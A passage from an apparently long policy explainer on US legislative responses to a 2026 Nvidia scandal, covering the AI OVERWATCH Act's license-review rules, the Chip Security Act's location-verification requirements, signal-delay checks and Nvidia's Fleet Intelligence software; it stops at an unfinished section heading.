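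The largest visible change was in how Republican committee chairs treated the administration. Until then, Republicans had done very little oversight of Trump's White House, according to *Republicans demand more answers on NVIDIA scandal* (Dupree, 2026). In early December, Tim Scott of South Carolina, the chair of Senate Banking, threatened Lutnick with a subpoena. He opened Huang's hearing on December 3 by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said the main questions were about Huang's profits and why the government had let him put national security at risk, not about whom he had slept with.

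This is clearer evidence that senators are acting differently than that they have changed their minds. Neither Scott's opening remark nor Cramer's threat committed him to voting for a particular bill, and a senator can want answers from Nvidia while leaving licensing decisions to the president.

### The leadership contest and the proposed committees

Schumer had to defend his own job while he was pressing for the bills. On November 12 Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would run against him for majority leader, saying that voters had asked for a break with the status quo as well as with Trump. Van Hollen made AI a large part of his campaign. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI.

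He set out his plan in a letter to John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. The Senate would take up bipartisan AI bills, create a joint committee on AI with the House and give existing committees a stronger oversight role. His proposals included mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and a ban on AI systems improving themselves in ways that could let them escape human control. He also proposed stronger export controls, but Schumer already supported those, so Democratic senators had little reason to prefer one man to the other on chips.

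A spokesperson for Schumer replied that the senator had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. In late November, a tracker called The 29th Vote, named for the number needed to win, counted 16 senators for Schumer and six for his challenger, Van Hollen, with about 31 undecided or unclear. Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley and Elissa Slotkin backed Van Hollen.

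Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1, and Dupree wrote that he won easily. *Huang tells Congress he didn't believe affair partner was Chinese spy* (Desjardins, 2026) reported that House members questioned Huang behind closed doors the same day. Schumer, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, keeps control of the Senate's schedule. He has not said whether he supports the joint committee, so its prospects remain in doubt.

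House Democrats face a similar decision. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Select committees usually investigate and hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor, and they end with each Congress unless the House renews them. The House already has a select committee on China, which took part in questioning Huang.

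Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying to protect their jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues describe this as opposition to an AI committee, but the Semafor link they give refers to the China committee. The same objection may apply to both, because either could draw attention and witnesses away from the permanent committees. Neither would necessarily change which committees handle a chip bill.

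### Did the scandal create a majority for controls?

The scandal might have persuaded lawmakers who had been content to let Nvidia sell. Johnson's comment about changing minds and Republican chairs' sudden willingness to confront the administration both support this. But Johnson did not say whose minds he meant, and the best-known supporters of the bills had all taken their positions publicly months or years earlier.

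There is stronger evidence that a majority was already forming and that the scandal sped it up. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 2 for chip restrictions in January. In July the Senate's leaders put all three bills in the manager's amendment to the defense bill, a step that Rocco welcomed on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. On November 10, Hess (2026) described Congress in *Nvidia could face more scrutiny by new Congress* as "already advancing" bills to stop the flow of advanced chips.

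Chinese experts quoted by the state newspaper Global Times similarly said that Washington had wanted tighter controls long before Huang resigned and was using the controversy as a pretext. The dates support the first claim but fit the second less well, since lawmakers who had argued for the same restrictions a year earlier did not need the scandal to justify them.

Early support did not guarantee that the bills would pass. Congress had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous defense bill despite support in both parties, and in September 2026 Democrats were still asking Republicans to allow votes on the new bills. Republican leaders had no reason to risk a fight with Trump and Nvidia until the scandal made Nvidia's lobbying an embarrassment and its export compliance a subject for hearings.

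The election may also have made Republicans bolder. A president whose party has just lost both chambers is less able to reward or punish its members, and Republicans knew that Democrats could write their own chip bill in January if this Congress did nothing. Only five days separated the first report on Huang from the election, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Talking Points Memo said a veto-proof majority was possible, but Cramer was already allowing that pressure from Trump might make Republicans lose interest.

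## The AI OVERWATCH Act: a chip ban and a vote for Congress on licenses

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on chip sales to China into law, so a president could no longer lift them alone, as Trump did in January 2026. Lawmakers have produced several versions, which differ on whether BIS could ever license a Blackwell chip for China and whether Congress would get a special procedure for blocking other licenses.

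Brian Mast introduced the House bill, H.R. 6875, on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 decision. All six original cosponsors were Republicans, but Democrats including Gregory Meeks and Brad Sherman joined later, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. Jim Banks introduced the Senate bill, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026, with Elizabeth Warren as co-lead. The other original cosponsors were two Republicans, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, and two Democrats, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank.

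### Which chips and buyers the bills cover

The House text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), and the Senate text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), define a "covered" chip in nearly the same way. They include everything in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the Commerce Control List, anything substantially similar, and any chip that meets one of these tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
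- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, connections to other chips of 1,100, or a combined 1,700

Both bills leave out chips that companies neither design nor market for data centers, such as gaming cards.

The last test closes the gap that Nvidia used when it designed the H20. That chip falls just below the thresholds in the first three tests, but its memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit. Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* that the bill would let Nvidia keep shipping the H20 without a license, but under the House text Nvidia would need one.

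The Senate bill adds a second class, "restricted" chips, for which BIS would have to refuse every license. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. The 21,000 limit is the same as in the January 2026 rule. The B200 is restricted. The H200, with a density of about 19, is below both the 21,000 TPP limit and the density limit, so it is covered but not restricted, and BIS could still license it.

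For chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, the Senate bill sets much lower limits, starting at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia therefore could not design a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,000, even though AMD could apply to sell its older MI325X, which has a slightly higher TPP. The definition of a restricted chip does not take memory into account, so a new chip with a low TPP and very fast memory, which could be good at running models, would still be eligible for a license.

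The Senate bill would bar BIS from changing the thresholds until two years after Commerce sends Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. Any change after that would need a majority vote of the agencies that review licenses. The House bill sets the wait at 18 months. During the wait, BIS could not loosen the thresholds as chips improve or tighten them if a manufacturer found a way around them.

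Both bills cover buyers in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The House bill also names Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The Senate bill omits Venezuela but lets the secretary of state add other countries under US arms embargo. Both bills cover companies elsewhere if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these countries, so sales to a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance would need a license, as would sales to its Beijing offices. BIS could not meet the requirement with a general license covering many sales at once.

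### What Commerce would have to certify

At least 30 days before approving a license for a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The package would include the buyer's name, the quantity, the technical specifications, the license conditions, and several certifications with the analysis behind them.

Under the most demanding requirement, BIS would have to certify that there are enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. The Senate bill adds that the US government must have no information indicating such support. That would be very hard to certify for Tencent and the other buyers on the Pentagon's list. BIS would also have to explain how the license deals with China's policy of military-civil fusion.

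Another certification states that the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. The bills do not set a number for how much the lead may shrink. A strict reading would rule out almost any sale, because each H200 that arrives in China narrows the lead slightly unless it replaces a Chinese chip. But a few thousand chips hardly change the national total, so a looser reading would permit most sales.

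The two bills also differ on American supply. Under the House bill, BIS must certify that there are enough chips and components to meet "the entirety of the demand" of American buyers. BIS could seldom have certified this truthfully in 2026, when developers were competing for every available chip. The Senate bill requires only that the sale not harm the defense industrial base, including the availability of chips to Americans.

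These certifications might stop more sales than a vote in Congress would. But Commerce would write them, and neither bill penalizes a lenient one. The main checks would be that the committees could read the analysis and that the director of national intelligence could attach a separate assessment.

### How Congress could block a license

Under the House bill, BIS may not issue the license if Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale within the 30 days. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers, and the president can veto it.

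The House bill uses the Senate's fast-track rules for arms sales, from a 1976 law, to keep opponents from delaying a resolution until time runs out. Senators can force such a resolution out of committee after ten days, and debate is limited to ten hours, so a minority cannot filibuster it. In the House, the resolution would get priority on the floor only after a committee had reported it, so a committee chair who opposed it could still hold it up.

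The Senate bill has no such provision. It gives the two committees 30 days' notice, or 60 if BIS sends the package between July 10 and September 7, a period that usually includes Congress's summer recess. Congress could use that time to question Commerce or pass an ordinary law, but it would have no faster procedure for a vote.

Mast offered a third version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defense bill. The text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), combines the Senate's ban on restricted chips with a joint resolution on other licenses and leaves out the fast-track rules. BIS would have to wait 60 days in the summer, but a resolution could block a sale only if Congress enacted it in the first 30, so the extra month would not give Congress more time.

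### The record of arms sales review

Supporters, including FDD Action in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), compare the bill to the process Congress has used since 1976 to review large foreign arms sales. Under that process, the president notifies Congress of a planned sale and then waits, usually for 30 days, or 15 for close allies.

At first, Congress could block a sale with a resolution that did not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional, because an act with the force of law has to be presented to the president. In 1986 Congress switched to joint resolutions, which the president can veto, so it now usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wants.

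No joint resolution has ever stopped an arms sale. Congress came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution after dropping the Stinger missile from the package, and the Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override him fell one vote short. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

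That record understates the influence of the review. Presidents have changed or delayed sales to avoid losing a vote, as Reagan did with the Stingers. Senior members of the foreign affairs committees also hear about many sales before the formal notice and can ask for a hold, which administrations have usually respected. The chip bills do not create holds, but an administration might withdraw a license application that the committees attacked. It would have less reason to do so if it cared more about relations with Beijing than about criticism from Congress.

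### One H200 license, step by step

Suppose the House bill is law and BIS wants to let Tencent buy 10,000 H200s. Commerce has already submitted its strategy, so BIS is free to grant licenses.

1. BIS checks the chip. The H200 is covered, so BIS has to send the application to Congress.
2. BIS sends the package on March 1, 2027. It certifies that Tencent will not help China's military and explains why the Pentagon's list does not change its view.
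3. Opponents introduce a joint resolution the next day. The Senate committee does not act, so senators force the resolution out after ten days. Both chambers pass it on March 15.
4. Trump has ten days to sign or veto it, not counting Sundays. He vetoes it on the last one, March 26, a Friday.
5. Both chambers have to override him by Tuesday, March 30. If either fails, BIS can issue the license the next day.

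The president could thus use up more than a third of the 30 days. Congress could still pass a law against the sale later, but by then BIS might have issued the license and some of the chips might already be in China.

The table compares the votes that each step would take, if every member voted, with the seats that Democrats will hold from January.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
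|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Pass the Senate under fast-track rules | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate without those rules | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats voted together, they could pass a resolution under the House bill without any Republican votes. To override a veto, they would also need about 18 percent of House Republicans and eleven Senate Republicans, a quarter of the total. Banks, Cotton and Ricketts would be obvious candidates for three of those eleven votes. The 42 to 2 committee vote suggests that many House Republicans support the idea of review. But voting against a particular sale that Trump has just defended with a veto is harder, and members of his party refused to do so in the 2019 votes on arms sales.

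### Licenses already granted

Either bill would cancel every existing license to export covered chips to Chinese buyers on the day it became law, including the unused part of the H200 and MI325X approvals. Buyers would not have to return chips already delivered.

BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after Commerce sent Congress its strategy. The Senate bill would require BIS to refuse each application within one business day of receiving it. The House bill calls for a national security strategy, and the Senate bill for an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Neither bill sets a deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to resume sales could write it quickly, while one that wanted to block sales to China could leave it unfinished for years.

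In the strategy, Commerce would have to address the main argument for selling by determining whether China would stop or slow its efforts to make its own AI chips if its companies could buy American ones. It would also have to compare Chinese and American production and estimate, where feasible, what China could achieve with only its own chips and chipmaking machines. Beijing's efforts to discourage H200 purchases suggest it intends to build up its own industry either way.

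### What changed on the way into the defense bill

By July the Senate's defense bill contained a narrower ban. It would prohibit exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Commerce would have to certify that sales of weaker chips would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or help unauthorized parties gain remote access.

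These conditions are closer to the January rule than to Banks's April bill. His summary describes the measure as putting Trump's H200 rule into law, and it mentions neither the certification about America's lead in computing power nor the cancellation of licenses. That description would be odd for a bill that canceled the licenses BIS had granted under the rule.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described the version that House and Senate leaders had negotiated by early December. That version would bar Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and deal with Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers. Leaders had not released the text by December 4, so readers can check these reports only against the earlier versions.

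| Version | Blackwell-class chips | Blocking other licenses | Remote access | Existing licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Licenses possible after review | Joint resolution within 30 days, fast-track rules | No ban | Canceled |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No licenses, no end date | 30 or 60 days' notice only | No ban | Canceled |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | No licenses, no end date | Joint resolution within 30 days, ordinary rules | No ban | Canceled |
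| Senate defense bill, July 2026, as Banks summarized it | No licenses for 18 months | Certification to Congress | Part of the certification | Not mentioned |
| Negotiated version, December 2026, as Faisal reported it | No licenses for at least 18 months | 30 days to block | Covers overseas data centers | Not mentioned |

The 18 months match Banks's July summary but not his original bill, in which the ban had no end date. If the defense bill became law at the end of December 2026 and the 18 months started then, the ban would expire around the end of June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. He could then allow Blackwell sales unless Congress extended the ban, although Nvidia's best chips would probably be well ahead of Blackwell by then.

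Every earlier text includes the 30-day window, but only Mast's two versions give Congress a way to block a license. The negotiated window's usefulness to Congress depends on whether it includes the fast-track rules that prevent a filibuster.

Remote access is the largest addition. The House and Senate bills mention it only in the security standards for American cloud companies and, in the House bill, as a subject for the strategy. The July certification seems to concern chips that Nvidia exports to China under a license, while the language Faisal describes covers chips that Chinese companies rent in third countries. He attributes that language to Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican who once headed BIS. The agency's November 2026 rule already requires a license for some of these rentals, but a statute would be harder to undo.

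### The objections and the sponsors' replies

The bill would bring Congress into licensing decisions that it has left to specialists since 2018. Members have neither the staff nor the technical knowledge to judge every buyer, and they might treat a license as a chance to look tough on China. Supporters reply that Congress has handled arms sales this way for 50 years and that BIS would still do the detailed work. The volume looks manageable, since all the approvals up to May came from 21 applications. BIS also checked some of those buyers poorly, which weakens the argument for leaving everything to specialists.

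Nvidia could lose a sale during a 30- or 60-day wait if a Chinese buyer needed chips at once. The wait would not affect sales to most of the world, and both bills would speed up some of those sales. BIS would designate "trusted" American companies that could send covered chips to data centers abroad without a license under the main AI chip rules, if they kept ownership and control of the chips. Such a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership by people or companies from the covered countries to 10 percent, and pass annual audits or sign attestations. The Senate bill also requires strong know-your-customer standards. Megaspeed could not have qualified, because the exemption is only for American companies.

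In Tiahrt (2026), *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, objected to the effect on the industry and urged lawmakers to protect American technology without harming AI chip companies. The immediate loss to Nvidia would be small, since licensed sales to China made up only about 2 percent of its revenue and had already stopped. The longer-term worry is that Nvidia's customers in China would switch to Chinese chipmakers. Banks replied that the chips power military as well as commercial AI, and that the winner of the race "will determine the future of global military superiority".

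The White House could also object that the bill takes a bargaining tool from the president. A ban in law would prevent Trump from, for example, offering Blackwell chips in return for rare earths, and the Senate text gives him no power to waive it. The sponsors want that result because they don't think chips should be part of a trade deal. They also have the stronger constitutional argument, since the president's licensing power comes from Congress. Banks adds that the bill would "reinforce President Trump's policy". That is true of the ban on Blackwell, but it doesn't address the objection that the president would lose the option of changing that policy.

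The remote access provision may be the hardest to enforce. A cloud company knows who is paying it, but a Chinese developer can rent through a reseller in Singapore or set up a company there with no visible link to China. The provider may see how much computing power the customer uses without knowing what model it is training or for whom. The bills' standards for trusted companies address this problem best, calling for security against unauthorized remote access and, in the Senate version, for checks on customers. But those standards would apply only to companies that sought the exemption. A foreign provider that did little to check its customers could still rent to a Chinese developer that hid its identity, and BIS would have to find out before it could act.

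## The Chip Security Act and checks on where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require checks on whether AI chips sold abroad have been diverted to China or another forbidden destination. It would not change which chips companies may sell, or to whom. Most screening now happens before a sale, and BIS has few people to track chips afterward. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS's limited resources have made cracking down on smuggling "almost impossible".

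### Sponsors and votes

Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705, on May 8, 2025. BillTrack50 lists eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill, H.R. 3447, a week later with three other Republicans and four Democrats. One of the Democrats was Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips.

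The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 (Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). Neither of the two members who had opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January voted against it, though one or both may have been absent. This bill is easier to support because it blocks no sales. Huizenga offered a revised text in June as an amendment to the House defense bill.

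### What the first version required

The Senate text of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before its export. The requirement would have applied to sales to allies, and also when an owner sent a chip from one foreign country to another or transferred it within a country. It would have covered the AI chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the Commerce Control List, and some related products. Commerce would have had to use techniques already feasible at enactment rather than wait for better ones.

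Anyone with a license or other authorization to export a covered chip would also have had to report to the head of BIS on learning, from credible information, that:

- the chip was somewhere other than the location in the application
- it had gone to a different user
- someone had tampered with it or tried to, for example by faking its location

This duty might have missed sales like those to Megaspeed, which did not need a license at the time.

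The bill would also have required Commerce and the Defense Department to assess stronger mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify what work a chip is doing and ways to change how a chip functions if someone acquired it illegally. They would have had to estimate the costs, the effect on performance, the risk of new security flaws and how much it would cost to defeat each method on a large scale. If Commerce judged any of the mechanisms appropriate, it would have had two years to make them mandatory. Annual reviews would have followed for three years.

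In return, the sponsors offered exporters the prospect of looser export controls. The reviews were to recommend where the government could relax them for chips that carried the mechanisms. According to the bill's opening, better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries.

### How the bill became more flexible

A House draft from July 15, 2025, U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), already allowed alternatives to an electronic check. The June 2026 text, which the House Rules Committee published, kept them. Commerce could choose from four kinds of mechanism:

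- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company headquartered in the US that keeps continuous control of them, or from another party that Commerce considers reliable
- "ping-based" location verification, in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

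Commerce could vary the method by region and company. For example, it might accept attestations for an American cloud company's data center in Ireland but require pings from a young company in Malaysia.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who wants a stricter law, quotes the text that the House committee passed in March. The table compares that text with the versions before and after it.

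| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required check | Location verification on the chip | Any listed mechanism | Any listed mechanism, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Required, on credible information | Required, when a check fails | Optional, when a check fails |
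| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Under the later texts, BIS would receive a report of any check that fails to rule out diversion, once the owner has had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This is a better trigger than credible information because a missed check leaves a record even if the seller avoids acquiring information. In June, however, the text changed from requiring Commerce to issue the reporting rule to allowing it to do so.

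If the June text became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on the costs and the best mechanisms by July 29, 2027, propose rules by September 27 and issue a final rule by the end of the year. Under the original bill, the requirement would have taken effect by June 29. Stronger mechanisms could take until about the end of 2030, since Commerce would have two years to study them and two more to act on the study. Rehman thinks these timelines are far too long given how fast AI is developing.

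Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Audits also need inspectors, and a shortage of inspectors is one of the main reasons for wanting location verification. If the Commerce Department chose audits for most buyers, it would face that shortage again.

The June text also would not oblige Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location verification. The pings it describes would run in software or firmware, the built-in code that operates a chip. Its mandatory checks cover exported chips, not those inside the United States, so they would miss a chip that a smuggler bought from an American owner and took abroad, unless Nvidia put the same software on every chip. The rule would cover chips already abroad only if their owners moved or transferred them again.

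The version House and Senate leaders negotiated in December would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", according to Faisal. This is much closer to Huizenga's text than to Cotton's. A buyer's count of its chips would not have satisfied the original bill. Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said on December 3 that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which describes the original better than the compromise. Leaders had not released the compromise text by December 4, so its deadline and reporting duty remain unknown.

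### How signal delay limits distance

Supporters of the bill favor verifying a chip's location by measuring how long a signal takes to reach it and come back. No signal can travel faster than light, so a fast reply must come from nearby. A chip's internet address is not enough on its own, because the owner can disguise it.

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key, which stays in its hardware. The manufacturer keeps a matching public key with the chip's serial number.
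2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature means that the reply came from that chip's key, and the random number means that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
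5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so the calculation is:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Suppose the server is in Singapore. Beijing is about 4,500 km away, so a signal needs at least 2 × 4,500 ÷ 200 = 45 milliseconds to get there and back. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so the round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in either city.

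Some links, such as radio, carry signals at close to the full speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious checker would use that figure, which raises the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km but doesn't change the answer for Beijing and Hong Kong.

In practice, a signal takes longer than the minimum. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. The server has to treat all of this as travel time, so each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. The chip may be closer than this limit but not farther away. Several servers can narrow the location, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

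Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That distance corresponds to only about a third of a millisecond of delay, so a server would have to be close to the data center to achieve this accuracy. Telling Malaysia from China takes much less precision, but the task is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if it received a reply in well under 2 milliseconds.

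### What a reply can and cannot prove

A fast, valid reply proves that the chip's key was within a certain distance of the server at that moment. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The proof depends on the key staying inside the chip, because another device with a copy of the key could reply in the chip's place. The bill therefore orders studies of tampering and its cost.

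A slow reply proves very little, since the network may have been busy. A chip that doesn't reply at all might be in a crate on its way to China, or it might be broken, switched off for maintenance or deliberately cut off from the internet for security. A failed check is best treated as a reason to send someone to look. BIS would learn which chips were missing and who last had them, but not where they were.

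This would still help a great deal with diversion. Smugglers have been able to count on months or years before anyone noticed, and regular checks could reduce that to days. Because each chip has its own key, the checks would also make it harder for an owner to show inspectors the same racks twice or fill a room with dummy servers.

Location verification does not detect remote access, because a chip rented remotely is still where it should be. The June text directs Commerce to look for ways of detecting chips that people have illegally "diverted or accessed", but the mandatory checks cover only diversion.

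### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, a week after Huang's return, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, as Megaspeed does. Nvidia described the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It introduced the tool in 2025 and offers it free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

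The software estimates location from communication delays and from telemetry, the data that servers record about their own operation (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly already had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

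Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips. By comparison, Megaspeed alone acquired more than 136,000. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not say when the new requirement would take effect.

The software resembles the ping option in the Chip Security Act, and a customer that used it might satisfy Commerce's rule. The Act would go further in several respects:

- **Who is covered.** Nvidia's requirement applies to one type of customer. The Act would cover AI chips exported to any buyer abroad, including universities, telephone companies and governments, and would bind AMD and other chip designers as well.
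- **Who sees the results.** Nvidia's customers hold the evidence until BIS conducts an audit. Under the Act, Commerce could require a report whenever a check fails. It could also keep a central record of each chip's location and current user.
- **What happens to those who refuse.** Nvidia can stop supplying a customer, as it did with Megaspeed, but the customer keeps its chips and may find another supplier. Breaking a rule under the Act would violate export law and could bring fines or a denial order.
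- **Who can change the rule.** Nvidia can relax its own requirement whenever it likes. Commerce would need a new rule or a formal waiver.

Nvidia can act sooner than the government, though, because it doesn't have to wait a year for a final rule. Its software can also cover chips that customers already have, and Nvidia plans to keep visiting customer sites after shipment. When Megaspeed refused access to its Malaysian sites, the software could have given Nvidia some evidence without a visit. If Megaspeed had refused to install it, that could have warned Nvidia earlier.

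Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the software helps detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He called for companies and the government to share information, as they would under the Act's reporting rule if Commerce decided to issue it.

### Trials, costs and technical reviews

Before the House bill existed, Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Developers have since demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports the bill.

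In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

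Foster has a stake in the bill, he had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. But 18 days after the interview, Nvidia made its own location software mandatory for some customers. That is hard to explain if the company thought the idea was unworkable, and it is no longer credible to call the basic technique "infeasible."

It is still partly fair to call the checks "untested". A demonstration on a few H100s can show that a chip can sign a challenge quickly enough, and Nvidia's 100,000 chips show that the software can run on a large scale, but neither shows how well the checks work when the owner is trying to defeat them. Nvidia's announcement also doesn't give an error rate, which will determine much of the cost. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips missed a check in a month because of repairs or network faults, someone would have to resolve 1,000 cases.

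Cotton's bill and Huizenga's amendment don't include a cost estimate, but both require Commerce to produce one. If Commerce relied on software and firmware, companies would not have to redesign their chips, and a network of servers to send challenges should be cheap compared with chips that sell for $25,000 or more each. Audits are likely to cost more because inspectors have to travel to every site and count the chips.

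### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely, and geofencing disables it automatically outside an approved area. Location verification doesn't need either one, or a hidden backdoor, because the chip responds to a challenge and keeps working whatever the result.

Fears of a kill switch had some basis in the bill's history. Foster's first plan, as he described it to Reuters, would have kept chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. Cotton's bill ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, and Commerce could have required such a method. Huizenga's amendment dropped that part of the study.

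China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. Nvidia adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, replies that the bill's supporters don't want these either and that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

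The June text is weaker than that. It says that nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to require" a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. Commerce would not have to require a kill switch, but this sentence doesn't forbid it from doing so, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable chips without due process. A plain prohibition would reassure foreign buyers more than this wording does.

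The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a different objection, that mandatory location verification would create vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems that run on them, including those of American allies. This is plausible, because any software that responds to outside messages can have flaws, and a flaw in software on every AI chip would be valuable to attackers. Foreign spies would also have reason to target a central record of where the chips are and who uses them.

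Huizenga's amendment addresses part of the risk. Under it, the Act could not be read to require a mechanism that "meaningfully" undermines cybersecurity, and Commerce would have to consult security experts. Data centers that keep their chips off the internet could use audits or attestations instead. CSIS says the safeguards work "in theory", since they depend on Commerce recognizing a dangerous design before requiring it. Nvidia also has a harder time pressing the objection now that it asks some customers to run its Fleet Intelligence location software on their servers.

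### Would customers turn to Chinese chips?

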